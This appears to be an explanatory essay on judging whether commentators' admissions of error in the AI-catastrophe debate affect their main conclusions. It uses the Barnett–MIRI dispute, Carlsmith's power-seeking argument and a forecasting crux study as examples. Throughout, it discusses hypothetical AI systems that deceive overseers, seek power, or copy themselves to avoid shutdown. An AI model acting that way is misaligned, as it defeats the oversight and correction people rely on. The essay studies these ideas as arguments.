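# How to tell whether an admission of error touches a commentator's main claims in the debate on AI risk

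## What a concession is and why an outsider struggles to judge its weight

Most people follow the debate on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe through commentators, such as researchers, company heads, journalists and bloggers, who publish warnings or argue that the warnings are overblown. Both camps make forecasts and factual claims, and some of these turn out to be false. Occasionally a commentator makes a concession, which is a public admission that something they said or believed was wrong. Only some concessions change the case the commentator has been making, and it is hard to tell which ones from their wording.

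Suppose a commentator has argued for years that advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe. The only reason she has given is that training teaches AI systems to deceive the people who oversee them. In one interview she says, "I told you a big laboratory would release its next model by June. I was wrong, and I'm sorry I sounded so sure." In another she says, "I told you that training teaches these systems to deceive us. I was wrong, and I'm sorry I sounded so sure." She apologizes in the same words both times, but the June date never supported her warning, so only the second admission removes her reason for it.

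A commentator's main conclusion is the claim they most want the audience to accept. For this commentator it is that AI may well cause a catastrophe; for a sceptic it might be that fears of catastrophe are misplaced. A load-bearing concession gives up the main conclusion, or a reason without which the main conclusion would be much less likely. The admission about deception is one. Another would be a sceptic granting that AI systems can work unsupervised, after dismissing the danger on the grounds that they cannot. Every other concession is light, meaning it leaves the main conclusion about as well supported as before. The weight of a concession is how much support it removes from the main conclusion, however much it embarrasses the speaker.

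Light concessions come in four kinds, and a single admission can belong to more than one. A peripheral concession concerns a point that was never a reason for the main conclusion, as when a sceptic admits that he credited a chatbot to the wrong company. In a flattering concession, the admitted fault is close to a virtue, as when a worried researcher regrets having been too careful, for years, about alarming the public. An excusing concession blames the error on timing, bad luck or an event nobody could foresee, as when a forecaster whose predicted disaster failed to arrive in 2025 says she had everything right except the year. A conditional concession includes an "if", a "but" or a changed definition that keeps the main conclusion intact. For example, a sceptic who once denied that chatbots can reason may grant that they do, "if reasoning just means getting the right answer", and still dismiss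 the danger.

### What a novice can go by

The opening pair is easy to sort because the invented commentator has only one reason. Real commentators may have several, some of them technical, and a listener has to understand how they fit together to know whether a conceded point mattered. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) explained why that is hard for a novice, someone who cannot judge the technical arguments directly and must judge the people who make them. Goldman's novice hears two people who claim expertise contradict each other, and he either has no opinions on the subject or does not trust his own enough to settle the dispute. Many statements in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot establish whether they are true from what he knows. Even where he can follow the evidence, he is badly placed to judge how strongly it supports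 the conclusion. This last difficulty is the serious one for concessions, because their weight depends on how strongly the abandoned point supported the conclusion.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might still use. The first is how the experts perform in argument. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more, though smooth delivery proves little, since coaching can produce it. The second is agreement from other experts, and the third is the appraisal of people qualified to rate experts, including the degrees and posts they confer. The fourth is evidence of the experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. The fifth, which he thinks may be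 the best, is the experts' track records.

When followers copy a leader, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the leader's word. According to Goldman, if one expert believes a disputed claim, a second expert's agreement strengthens the case only if the second is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. If the second expert would agree 80% of the time either way, the agreement adds no evidence, however sincere it is.

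Goldman argues that people who know nothing of a subject can still check some of the experts' past claims, because a claim that only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but people there on that day will only need to look up. In the AI debate, claims about release dates and test scores become checkable in this way within months or years. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe may not become checkable until it is too late to use the answer. Many admissions of error will therefore probably concern small forecasts, which events can refute quickly, whether or not anything important depended on them.

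Concessions resemble two items on Goldman's list, though they are not on it themselves. The speaker reports a miss from his own track record, and he does so against his apparent interest. Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gives another reason to take concessions seriously. She argues that lay people should ask whether experts are honest and whether they respond to the evidence and arguments that others raise against their beliefs. Experts who do not hold themselves accountable to other inquirers' demands for justification make their own claims suspect. By that standard, someone who keeps repeating a refuted claim without answering the critics fails, while someone who says "you were right and I was wrong" passes, and a listener needs no technical knowledge to notice. This is probably why admitted error came to count as a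 sign of responsibility. A sound rebuttal would satisfy Anderson just as well, but a novice cannot easily tell a sound rebuttal from a hollow one. Anderson thinks that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily apply her criteria, at least to claims about global warming, though later critics doubt it.

### When a change of mind is evidence

Elise Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, asks what a listener learns when someone else changes their mind. She compares two versions of a disagreement in which Alex defends pragmatism as an approach to philosophy and Brisa rejects it. In the first, they have always disagreed. In the second, Alex used to reject pragmatism too. Woodard thinks Brisa should feel more pressure to reconsider in the second version, although she has heard no new argument. Alex's history gives her grounds to suspect that he has examined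 the matter longer or better than she has, and that there is evidence she hasn't seen. These are reasons to reopen the question, but they don't oblige her to agree with him. Woodard calls a genuine change of mind a kind of credential, meaning that it counts in favour of the person's judgement unless other facts cancel it.

A listener has to ask whether a change of mind is genuine before treating it as a credential. Woodard's doubtful cases include three nominees at the US Senate's 2025 confirmation hearings. One of them, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was a longtime critic of vaccines who declared his support for the polio vaccine in what looked to her like a bid for votes. Sincere reports can also mislead, because people retell their past to their advantage, and some announce a change of mind on a question they had never settled. When a whole group appears to shift, its members may only be saying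 aloud what they already thought.

A genuine change of mind can still have the wrong cause. If the change brings the person money, approval or comfort, Woodard calls it "Belief Because Benefit" and gives it little credit. If someone changes their mind even though they stand to lose by it, she calls it "Belief Despite Cost" and treats it as better evidence, though not proof, that good reasons caused the change. People who join cults can lose a great deal, but may feel that the emotional benefits outweigh the loss. An observer therefore has to judge the losses as the person experienced them, which is largely guesswork from a distance.

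Matthew Shields, in *On the value of changing your mind* (2025), gives more weight to what a person loses by admitting error. He worries that people can fake a concern for truth. A public relations expert defending a corporation offers arguments and evidence as if only their merit mattered, and may seem to welcome debate. Even a person who was right about everything might care only for the pleasure of being right. Admitting error takes that pleasure away, and when the person also loses income, friends or reputation, Shields thinks self-interest is about as poor an explanation for the admission as it can be. The loss must be substantial, so a moment's embarrassment followed by a large payment does not qualify. He does not give full credit to the lone dissenter either, who may lose a job over his views and still enjoy seeing himself as the last free thinker. One of his models is Diane Ravitch,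 a historian of education who spent years promoting standardized testing, including in government, and then became a vehement critic of it.

Dax Bennington's University of Arkansas dissertation, *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* (2020), is about experts who go from believing a claim to believing its opposite. He thinks the conversion of the physicist Richard Muller probably deserves lay people's attention. Muller was a climate sceptic who came to accept that the planet is warming and that humans are the main cause. Bennington's test has four parts: the expert keeps to the standards of evidence that the other experts in the debate use; the change appears to rest on evidence; no bias seems to explain it better; and the expert makes successful new predictions from the new view. The fourth part is hard to apply to AI catastrophe, for the same reason that track records are scarce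 there.

### Sincerity and weight

Nearly all of these questions are about the speaker: whether she meant the concession, whether evidence changed her mind, and what she lost by conceding. A listener can answer them all in her favour and still not know how much of her case is left. Woodard and Bennington had little reason to separate questions about the speaker from questions about her case, because in their main examples the change of mind covers the whole dispute. Alex now accepts the pragmatism he used to reject, and Muller accepts the warming he used to doubt. But a commentator on AI can change her mind about one claim and keep her conclusion.

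Suppose the commentator who apologised for the June date was entirely sincere, and even lost her newspaper column over it. Her admission would do well on both Woodard's and Shields's questions, but it would still be peripheral. Now imagine a sceptic who announces that catastrophe is likely after all, in the same week that he takes a well-paid post with a group campaigning on the danger. Listeners have good reason to doubt his motives, but his concession is still central because he has given up the position he used to defend. How far anyone should follow him is a separate question.

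Bennington comes closest to a measure of weight when he distinguishes central beliefs, on which many of a person's other beliefs depend, from peripheral ones. He uses the distinction to tell a conversion from an ordinary change of mind, and does not include it in the four parts of his test. It would not quite measure the weight of a concession, because a belief can be central to a person's thinking without supporting her main claim. A researcher might believe that today's chatbots will lead to machines of human ability, and might have based her career plans and most of her forecasts on that belief. Giving it up would change much of her thinking. But if her warning was about machines of human ability, however anyone builds them, the warning might still mostly hold.

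Goldman's reasoning about agreement is a better starting point. The listener can ask whether the commentator would be more likely to make this admission if her main conclusion were false than if it were true. People who are right about the danger of AI presumably misjudge release dates about as often as people who are wrong about it. If 30% of each group would have had to apologise for getting June wrong, the apology is no evidence either way about catastrophe.

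A novice who believes the commentator on trust has little except her reliability to go on, so any error should count a little against everything else she says. Shields notes that some onlookers do reason this way about people who admit mistakes. But one missed date among many forecasts changes her track record very little, and her candour in admitting it counts in her favour. The listener can't tell from either effect whether the argument for catastrophe has lost a premise.

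Light concessions are often the right ones to make. A commentator who got a date wrong should correct the date, and giving up her main conclusion as well would be a second mistake. Shields mentions the evolutionary biologist Daniel Bolnick, who realized that a striking result he had published came from faulty coding and contacted the publisher to retract the paper. One journalist thought he deserved a prize. The admission invalidated the paper's result but carried little weight against the theory of evolution, and Bolnick had no reason to suggest otherwise.

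## Establishing what the commentator argued before the concession

Bolnick's readers could see what he was retracting because the result and the argument for it were in one published paper. A commentator's case is usually scattered over years of posts, interviews and talks, so a listener has to piece it together before judging what an admission of error removes from it.

The listener first gathers dated statements the commentator made before the concession. One book or long essay, a talk and a few replies to critics are usually enough, as long as they come from different years. The listener writes down the commentator's main conclusion in one sentence, keeping any "may" or "probably", and lists her reasons underneath, each with its date and in her own words. A paraphrase can prejudge the answer. If she wrote "some models have misled their testers" and the listener notes down "AI is deceptive",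 a later correction about one test will seem to refute her whole case.

It is best to identify the commentator's main claims before reading her concession closely. Woodard warned that people retell their past to their advantage, and a commentator who has just lost a point will be tempted to say that she never relied on it much, while her critics will be tempted to say that her whole case depended on it. Both may believe what they say. Knowing which claim failed also biases readers, because they start to notice that claim in everything she wrote.

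After publication, authors may correct an online text or add notes explaining what they meant, so a dated copy from a web archive is better evidence of the original argument than the current page.

### The parts of an argument

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), divided arguments into parts that are useful for sorting such a list. When a commentator warns that AI may well cause a catastrophe because training teaches it to deceive, her claim is her main conclusion. Her grounds are the facts she offers for it, here the one about training. The warrant is the general rule that connects the grounds to the claim, perhaps that people cannot correct a system that hides what it is doing. The qualifier, "may well", shows how strongly she holds the claim. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would fail, such as "unless researchers learn to detect the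 deception".

Speakers often leave the warrant unstated, so a novice can easily miss it. Suppose this commentator says, "I was wrong to think we couldn't correct a system that deceives us." She hasn't withdrawn any facts about training, but those facts no longer support her warning. She could also lose her case by conceding the rebuttal that researchers can now detect the deception reliably.

It matters whether a commentator's reasons are joint or separate. Joint reasons support the conclusion only together. "AI systems will become more capable than people" and "their goals will conflict with ours" are joint reasons for expecting a catastrophe, because a very capable system with harmless goals is no threat, and people could probably contain a hostile but feeble one. Separate reasons each support the conclusion alone. Someone might fear a catastrophe because terrorists could use AI to design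 a disease, and also because AI systems could escape human control. Refuting one of these reasons would not refute the other. Sceptics also give separate reasons, for example that AI systems have no goals of their own, and that people could switch them off even if they did.

A novice can often tell whether reasons are joint or separate by crossing one out and reading what is left. If the rest still makes an argument, the reasons are probably separate. "Even if" and "besides" usually introduce a separate reason, but a numbered list doesn't help much, because authors number both kinds. Losing a joint reason can make the whole argument fail, while losing a separate one weakens it by an amount that takes some arithmetic to estimate.

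### Signs that a point was central

The list will probably mix reasons the commentator relied on with remarks she made in passing. Five features of the texts help readers tell them apart, and checking for these features takes no technical knowledge.

Connecting words are the plainest sign that a commentator is offering a claim as a reason, as when she writes that catastrophe is likely "because" of something or follows a point with "therefore". Such a word doesn't show how many other reasons she has, and in an interview she may have picked the one that was easiest to explain. "Because" can also introduce a motive, as in "I worry about this because I have children."

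If a point appears in the title or summary, somebody thought readers should remember it. At a newspaper, that person is often an editor, and authors themselves choose titles to attract attention. A listener should therefore check that the body of the text also argues for the point or relies on it.

A claim that a commentator repeated to three audiences, in 2016, 2019 and 2023, was probably not a passing thought. However, speakers also repeat good stories because audiences like them, and an author may hardly mention the belief she depends on most because she takes it for granted.

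The commentator's earlier arguments with critics are also useful. If she defended a point they attacked, she may have thought her argument needed it. How she defended it matters more than the fact that she did, because critics often attack whatever is easiest to refute and some people defend every sentence they have published. Offering evidence that the critics are wrong suggests that the point mattered to her, while replying that her conclusion stands even if they are right suggests that it didn't.

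The best evidence is a commentator's earlier statement of what would change her mind, because it shows how much weight she gave the point before she had any reason to exaggerate or minimize its importance. Few commentators make such statements. Some of these statements are too vague for any event to satisfy, and others name a condition so unlikely that the commentator risks nothing by offering it.

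### A disputed record: Barnett and MIRI

Sometimes the two sides disagree about whether there is anything to concede. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Its researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, a less pessimistic researcher, argued that three of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, should admit that part of this problem had turned out easier than they once thought.

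The evidence was GPT-4, a language model that the company OpenAI had released that March. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, observed that it usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what users meant rather than what they literally said. Other critics had already accused MIRI of predicting that AI would never grasp human values. Barnett rejected that accusation, and his own was narrower. He distinguished three things that people might want from an AI:

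- Understanding: the AI knows what people value.
- Specification: people have a usable procedure that tells them how good or bad any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person's judgement.
- Caring: the AI tries to bring the good outcomes about.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never seen getting an AI to understand human values as the obstacle, and had long thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he claimed that MIRI had also called it hard to specify those values, and that GPT-4 was now close to providing a specification. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and read the answer.

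All three researchers disagreed. Yudkowsky distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and wrote that the problem MIRI had meant "always in every instance" was getting human values into the AI's preferences. A defender of MIRI's view explained in the same discussion why an AI can predict well and still have the wrong preferences. An AI with false beliefs makes mistakes that expose them, but an AI with the wrong preferences can be just as good at astrophysics or economics.

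#### The older texts

The oldest text in the dispute, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), describes an imaginary machine that can make any specified outcome happen. A user whose mother is inside a burning building asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The machine blows up the building and hurls her body into the air. When he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

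The story is poor evidence that Yudkowsky expected AI to misunderstand people, because the machine in it accepts no English and has no mind. It is better evidence for Barnett's version, since the user cannot specify everything he wants. But Yudkowsky also wrote that a safe genie must share the wisher's values, which involves both specifying those values and making the genie care about them.

The later texts are just as mixed. Barnett quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares replied by quoting the paper's abstract, where he had written that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI warned that an AI smart enough to work out the intended goals might still not pursue them, just as people know what sex evolved for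 and use contraceptives anyway. In the next paragraph, MIRI called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, and suggested that AI could learn them from data instead.

In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because the order left out everything else he cared about. Soares said the critical work lay "mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting the AI correctly to the result. Barnett took this as a sign that MIRI worried both about specifying human values and about getting an AI to care about them.

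#### What the signs settle

In another post, Yudkowsky listed five theses, one of them that human values are complex, and wrote that they "seem to imply" a large extra difficulty in making AI safe. This wording shows that complexity was one of his reasons for expecting the difficulty, but it fits both sides' accounts of why complexity was a problem. Barnett takes the reason to be that people would struggle to specify their values, while MIRI takes it to be that so much would have to be put into the AI's preferences without error.

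An essay's title can mislead readers about its argument. People who defend MIRI's account often cite the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care", which is also the title of an essay by Bensinger. The phrase suggests that getting an AI to understand what people want is easy and getting it to care is hard. Barnett read the essay and found a different warning, about an AI that cares too much about the exact goal its programmers gave it and ignores what they meant.

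Worries about leaving something out of an AI's instructions appear in 2007, 2016 and 2017, which gives Barnett some support. Bensinger objected that a search of MIRI's website for "value identification", one of Barnett's names for specification, returned nothing, but MIRI may have discussed the idea without using that term. A colleague who had worked on MIRI's explanations made a stronger objection, that the cauldron was a simple, familiar story used to make abstract theory easier to picture. If so, its repetition shows how MIRI taught its argument, but not necessarily what the argument depended on.

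MIRI's defence against Barnett is weak evidence about its earlier position, because all of it dates from after GPT-4. Soares seems to have seen this problem, since he cited his old abstract partly to show that he wasn't suffering from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe one knew all along. The abstract does show that by 2016 he had distinguished understanding from acting as intended. Yudkowsky said he could have produced many more passages if his old conversations were archived in one place, but a novice can't count passages as evidence when nobody has produced them. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought MIRI's underlying view had hardly changed since 2016, though he granted that its members had never explained the relevant parts particularly clearly. He may be right about what they privately believed, but readers can check only what they published.

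None of the old passages that either side quoted names a language model with common sense as something that would make MIRI more hopeful. One defender was fairly sure that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would master language years before it surpassed people, he would not have thought a major part of the problem was solved, but nobody can test that now. The dispute did produce some new statements about what would shift a commentator's view. Vojta Kovarik, who shares much of MIRI's view, said he would update if developers could make language models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, without extra filters on inputs or outputs. Readers can compare any future concession of his with that statement.

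The accusation that MIRI expected advanced AI not to understand human values is false, judging by the evidence both sides quoted. Barnett's narrower claim has fair support, and Yudkowsky's "always in every instance" is hard to reconcile with Soares's remarks about extracting preferences. It is unclear from the texts how good a specification MIRI had in mind. Barnett counted ordinary human judgement as good enough. But a passage he cited from Arbital, a reference site with many pages by Yudkowsky, describes a procedure that gives "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory", which sounds like more than GPT-4 could offer. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had elsewhere set a much lower standard, an AI that doesn't kill everyone.

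#### What a concession would have cost

Even if Barnett is right about the history, MIRI would lose only one of two separate reasons for its main conclusion. An AI could be dangerous because people gave it the wrong goals, or because it didn't adopt the goals they gave it. Barnett himself said that GPT-4 did not solve the second problem. MIRI's defenders doubted that GPT-4 helped much even with the first, since anyone could already phone a person and ask what is good. Barnett thought a computer's judgement was more useful because developers could build it into the training of other systems, and reading old essays won't settle which side is right about this.

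Bensinger's one admission was that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would become so good with language so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. On MIRI's account of its old argument, the admission is peripheral because it concerns only the order in which abilities would arrive. Barnett suspected that specification had looked so hard partly because MIRI expected AI to learn language only at the last moment, too late to help. If he is right, the admission weakens a reason MIRI once gave.

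Both main texts have changed since publication. Barnett added a clarifying paragraph to his post, though he said that the version his critics answered already made the same point. In May 2024 Yudkowsky put a note above his 2007 essay saying that it concerned what a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could understand, and that its central example was not an AI. Readers now see that interpretation before the story. One reviewer on the forum where the dispute took place objected that the essay plainly works as a parable about AI, and that someone who reads it now knows its contents better than someone who remembers it from 2008.

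A year after his post, Barnett conceded that his careless wording had made a predictable misreading more likely. He said he hadn't changed his mind about the content, so the concession was minor. By late 2025 he was writing for the AI company Mechanize, which gives him an interest in the outcome but doesn't alter what MIRI wrote in 2017. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that people worried about AI have no standard argument that a critic can answer. They thought *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published that year, came closest to one. They found the book's evidence inadequate, but it is much easier to start a record of what someone argued before a concession from a single book with a known publication date than from fifteen years of posts and talks.

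## Working out how far the conclusion depends on the conceded point

A dated list of a commentator's reasons records what she argued before a concession, but a listener still has to estimate how much her main conclusion depended on the conceded point. One way is to ask how likely the conclusion would be if the point were true, and how likely if it were false. The swing is the first probability minus the second. Suppose a commentator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% if training teaches AI systems to deceive people, and at 25% if it doesn't. The swing is then 5 percentage points, or 0.05.

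People seldom go from certainty that a point is true to certainty that it is false, so the listener also has to consider how far the commentator's confidence fell. The rule is:

change in the conclusion's probability = swing × change in the point's probability

The rule works because the overall probability of catastrophe is an average of the "if true" and "if false" figures, weighted by how likely the commentator thinks the point is to be true. When she loses confidence in the point, the average moves toward the "if false" figure.

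Two commentators might both be 90% sure that training teaches AI systems to deceive. After the same experiment, both might say they were wrong and drop to 10%.

| | Catastrophe if the point is true | Catastrophe if it is false | Swing | Estimate before | Estimate after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.295 | 0.255 | 0.04 |
| Commentator B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.075 | 0.20 |

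Commentator A still puts the chance of catastrophe at about one in four, so her concession has little effect on her conclusion. Commentator B's estimate has fallen from more than one in four to about one in thirteen, so her conclusion depended heavily on the point she conceded. Even when a conclusion depends heavily on a point, a concession can have little effect if the commentator loses only a little confidence in that point. If B had admitted only that she was overconfident, and lowered her confidence in the point from 90% to 80%, her estimate would have fallen by 2.5 percentage points.

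Percentage points can mislead when the numbers are small. A sceptic who raises his estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% has moved by less than one point, but he now thinks the risk is ten times as large. The ratio is therefore also useful for judging how far a sceptic has moved.

The rule also assumes that the "if true" and "if false" figures stay the same, but sometimes the reason for a concession changes them too. If B stopped worrying about deception because researchers had learned to read what AI systems are planning, she should probably worry less about other dangers as well. Her estimate would then fall by more than 20 points.

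Few commentators publish the numbers this calculation needs. An interviewer can ask for them ("how worried would you be if you had been right about this?"), but otherwise the listener has to guess from the commentator's prior record. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University policy centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance, which a single probability often describes badly. The paper gives the example of a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star might be one in six or as high as four in six, and nobody can narrow that down without seeing the other faces. A listener can use a range to reflect this kind of uncertainty. If B's "if false" figure might be anything from 0.05 to 0.25, her concession lowers her estimate by between 4 and 20 percentage points, and it is too early to say whether her conclusion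 depends heavily on the conceded point.

### When every step is needed

Joint reasons, which support a conclusion only together, form a chain. Carlsmith (2021) published an unusually explicit one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while working at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth. His argument has six steps, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have come true.

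1. Developers will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research and persuasion: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use: 40%.
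4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. If Carlsmith had conceded that the third step deserved 10% instead of 40%, the product would have dropped to about 1.3%, so one admission would have removed three quarters of his estimate. Cutting any other step to a quarter of its value would have had the same effect, because the steps are multiplied together.

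The chain would yield about 12.8% if the third step were certain and 0% if it were false. Multiplying this swing of 12.8 points by the 0.30 fall in the step's probability gives a drop of a little under 4 points, the same answer as before.

Carlsmith thought some risk would remain even if a step in his argument were false. Someone might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or put one into use by accident. He thought such scenarios might add a percentage point or two. But he also wrote that he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the steps were false. Readers could compare any later concession of his with that statement.

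His numbers are much less stable than they look. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. A concession that took him from 5% to 4% would therefore mean very little. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, so nobody can use the original six figures to work out how much a concession after that date would lower it.

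An author also chooses how to divide an argument into steps. Carlsmith mentions the worry that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step pushes the answer too low. Merging steps can cause the opposite error by hiding how many things have to happen. He tried a three-step version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Strong incentives to build the systems are a separate step in the long version but do not appear in the short one. A listener who looked for a conceded point only among the numbered steps could miss it, so it is safer to estimate directly how much the point changes the conclusion.

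Some steps also can't be tested by experiment. *Why They Disagree*, a study by INSEAD researchers, sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Carlsmith's sixth step is partly moral, because a reader who expected AI systems to create a wonderful future without human control might reject it. A chatbot test is therefore unlikely to make Carlsmith concede that step.

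### When there are several routes

Giving up one of several separate reasons usually weakens a conclusion less than giving up a step in a chain. Suppose a commentator sees three independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so her overall estimate is 27.1%. If she decides that one route was never a real danger, her estimate falls by about 8 points to 19%, and she remains very worried. If Carlsmith gave up one step of his chain entirely, his estimate would fall to the point or two he allowed for other scenarios.

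Routes that look separate may share an assumption. Suppose all three need AI to surpass people, which she thinks is 50% likely, and each route would then have a 20% chance. Each is 10% likely overall, and the chance that at least one happens is 24.4%. Giving up one route lowers that chance to 18%, while conceding that AI will never surpass people lowers it to zero. The listener should look for a shared assumption before deciding that most of her case has survived.

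The same admission can therefore weaken one author's argument much more than another's. "I was wrong that training teaches AI systems to deceive us" would defeat the whole case of someone whose every scenario begins with a deceptive system. Someone who also fears that terrorists will use AI to design a disease, and that governments will hand their weapons over to it, could say the same thing and keep most of her worry.

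When one step in an author's argument fails, she can easily avoid the consequences by describing the remaining steps as separate routes to her conclusion. Say she wrote in 2021 that AI systems would deceive their overseers, that the overseers would therefore lose control, and that the systems would therefore take power. In 2025 she concedes that the deception isn't happening. "But that was only one of my worries," she adds. "We could still lose control, and AI could still take power." In her 2021 argument, both of those outcomes depended on the deception. They count as separate routes only if there is an explanation of how people would lose control of systems that are honest with them, and the listener can check whether she gave one before 2025.

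Her old estimate, if she published one, also helps. It should already have included any other routes she believed in, so losing one should lower the total unless something else has made her more worried. Carlsmith, for example, allowed only a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his chain. If he had later conceded a step and said that the other scenarios were enough to keep him at 5%, readers would have known that this was a new belief. New reasons for an old conclusion are sometimes good, but a listener should judge them as new arguments, without assuming that the old one survived.

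### What two camps said would move them

Carlsmith's numbers come from one person, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, collected similar numbers from both sides of the debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants.

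Eleven of the participants were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and two were experts in the field. The other eleven were researchers worried about AI risk, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The participants argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks, usually with a moderator, to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. A crux was a question, usually with an answer by 2030, whose answer would change someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as a catastrophe, which is a narrower definition than Carlsmith's.

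The group came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and more careful forecasts on four questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used those answers to work out how likely catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

The researchers scored each question by its "value of information", roughly how far the answer could be expected to move a person's estimate. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if not, it falls to 15.7%. That difference of 12.3 points made this a strong question by the study's standards, but its value was still only about 2% of the value of knowing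 for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The researchers used a logarithmic scale because they thought that going from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than going from 15% to 18%.

A second score measured how much closer an answer would bring two people who disagree. One of the highest-scoring questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

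The eight weeks of argument had little effect either. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), which covers this study and another, concluded that neither camp had changed its long-term estimates. The camps were much closer on the risk of extremely bad outcomes over a period of centuries, which both put at 30% to 40%.

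The individual questions are more useful than the overall result for judging concessions. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, depending on whether an event happens by 2030. The swings between the "if yes" and "if no" medians are rough, because the two medians may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: if yes | Worried: if no | Swing (points) | Sceptics: if yes | Sceptics: if no | Swing (points) |
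|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 6% | 32.4% | −26.4 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0 |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 18.9% | +21.1 | 0.20% | 0.12% | +0.08 |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 28% | 16.7% | +11.3 | 1.00% | 0.02% | +0.98 |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | +2.2 | 1.00% | 0.10% | +0.90 |
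| US economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0 |

Commentators often argue about whether AI will soon cause an economic boom, but the answer would not have changed the typical participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe in either camp. A worried commentator who reasoned like the median participant could therefore admit that she wrongly predicted a boom and keep her main estimate unchanged. Learning that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, however, would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%.

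Each camp's estimate was sensitive to whether people it trusted changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new information. An event's swing likewise includes the effect of whatever else people would infer from it. For example, someone might become more worried after governments passed strict AI laws because she would assume something alarming had persuaded them to act.

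A question's value of information can differ from its weight in a concession, because the score depends on how likely the event seemed beforehand, and by the time of a concession the question has usually been answered. In the careful round of forecasts, the median sceptic gave only a 0.25% chance to a series of AI disasters with a rising death toll, so the question scored almost nothing. But if the disasters happened, the median estimate would be 1.3% instead of 0.1%. A sceptic who then admitted he had been wrong to rule them out would be making one of the most significant concessions he could make.

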